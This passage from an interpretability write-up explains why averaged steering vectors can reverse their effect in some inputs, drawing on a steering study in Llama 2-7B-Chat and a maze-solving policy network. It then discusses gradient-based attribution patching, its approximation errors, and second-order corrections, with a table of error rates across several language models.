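A steering vector is usually the average difference in activations between pairs of runs, and averaging can hide variation between the pairs. Suppose a gem raises an activation by 2 in three of four equally common kinds of maze and lowers it by 1 in the fourth. The average change is +1.25. Adding this moves the activation towards its value with a gem in the first three kinds, but away from it in the fourth. The vector could therefore work well on average and have the opposite effect in a quarter of mazes.

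Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied such failures with 36 datasets of behaviours in the chat model Llama 2-7B-Chat. Besides the average effect, Braun measured the share of test questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way. Two properties of the activations predicted how reliably a vector would work:

- how closely the differences between individual pairs point in the same direction as the vector
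- how well the vector's direction separates the activations of positive examples from those of negative ones

Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour. Vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so a vector that works is not necessarily the network's only representation of the behaviour.

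The first predictor fits the cheese vector, which works only when the cheese is near its position in the maze used to compute the vector. Vectors from mazes with the cheese in widely separated positions hardly overlap, so their average should be a poor steering vector.

Mini and colleagues reported the median effect of subtracting the cheese vector. A median can't show whether steering reversed in a minority of mazes, so it would be useful to also report the share of mazes where it did. It would also help to plot the effect at each strength. Braun summarises steerability by fitting a straight line to the effects at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For the mouse, subtracting the cheese vector worked but adding it did not, so the slope of such a line would wrongly suggest some control in both directions.

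### Gradient estimates of a patch

Patching every component separately can take a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. If $M(a)$ is the measure of behaviour and the patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, then

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{exact effect}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components, which can be used to estimate the effect of patching each one. The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds for the whole change, so it can be wrong when the slope varies. With a rectifier, $M(a)=\max(0,a)$, a patch from −1 to 2 has an exact effect of 2, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at −1 is 0. A patch from 2 to −1 has an exact effect of −2, but the estimate is −3 because the slope at 2 is 1.

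In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured such errors in language models. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, rather than from the patched component. They correct for this by adding a second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the slope changes. They can also divide the patch into several steps and recalculate the first- and second-order terms at each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

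| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Correcting the gradient estimate often helps, but a single correction step made one case much worse, and the estimates for factual recall in Pythia hardly improved. These errors can hide an important component. Exact patching ranked one attention head in GPT-2 7th, but the gradient estimate ranked it 27th, and the correction only moved it up to 12th.

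Zhang and Wang also treat a large second-order term, relative to the estimate, as a warning sign. This may fail in policy networks with rectifiers, such as the maze network, because Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth functions. A rectifier's slope is constant on either side of zero, so the second-order term is zero almost everywhere. In the patch from 2 to −1, that term would be zero although the estimate is 50% too large. Recalculating the slope at several points would reduce the error. Hilton and colleagues did something similar for CoinRun when they averaged gradients along a path from zero.

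Exact patching is often practical in small policy networks. Testing each of the 128 channels in the maze network's middle layer takes 128 patched runs per maze. Testing all 32,768 activations separately takes far more, so a researcher might use gradients to choose which ones to patch exactly. Patching a random sample of the rest would help estimate how many important activations this selection left out.
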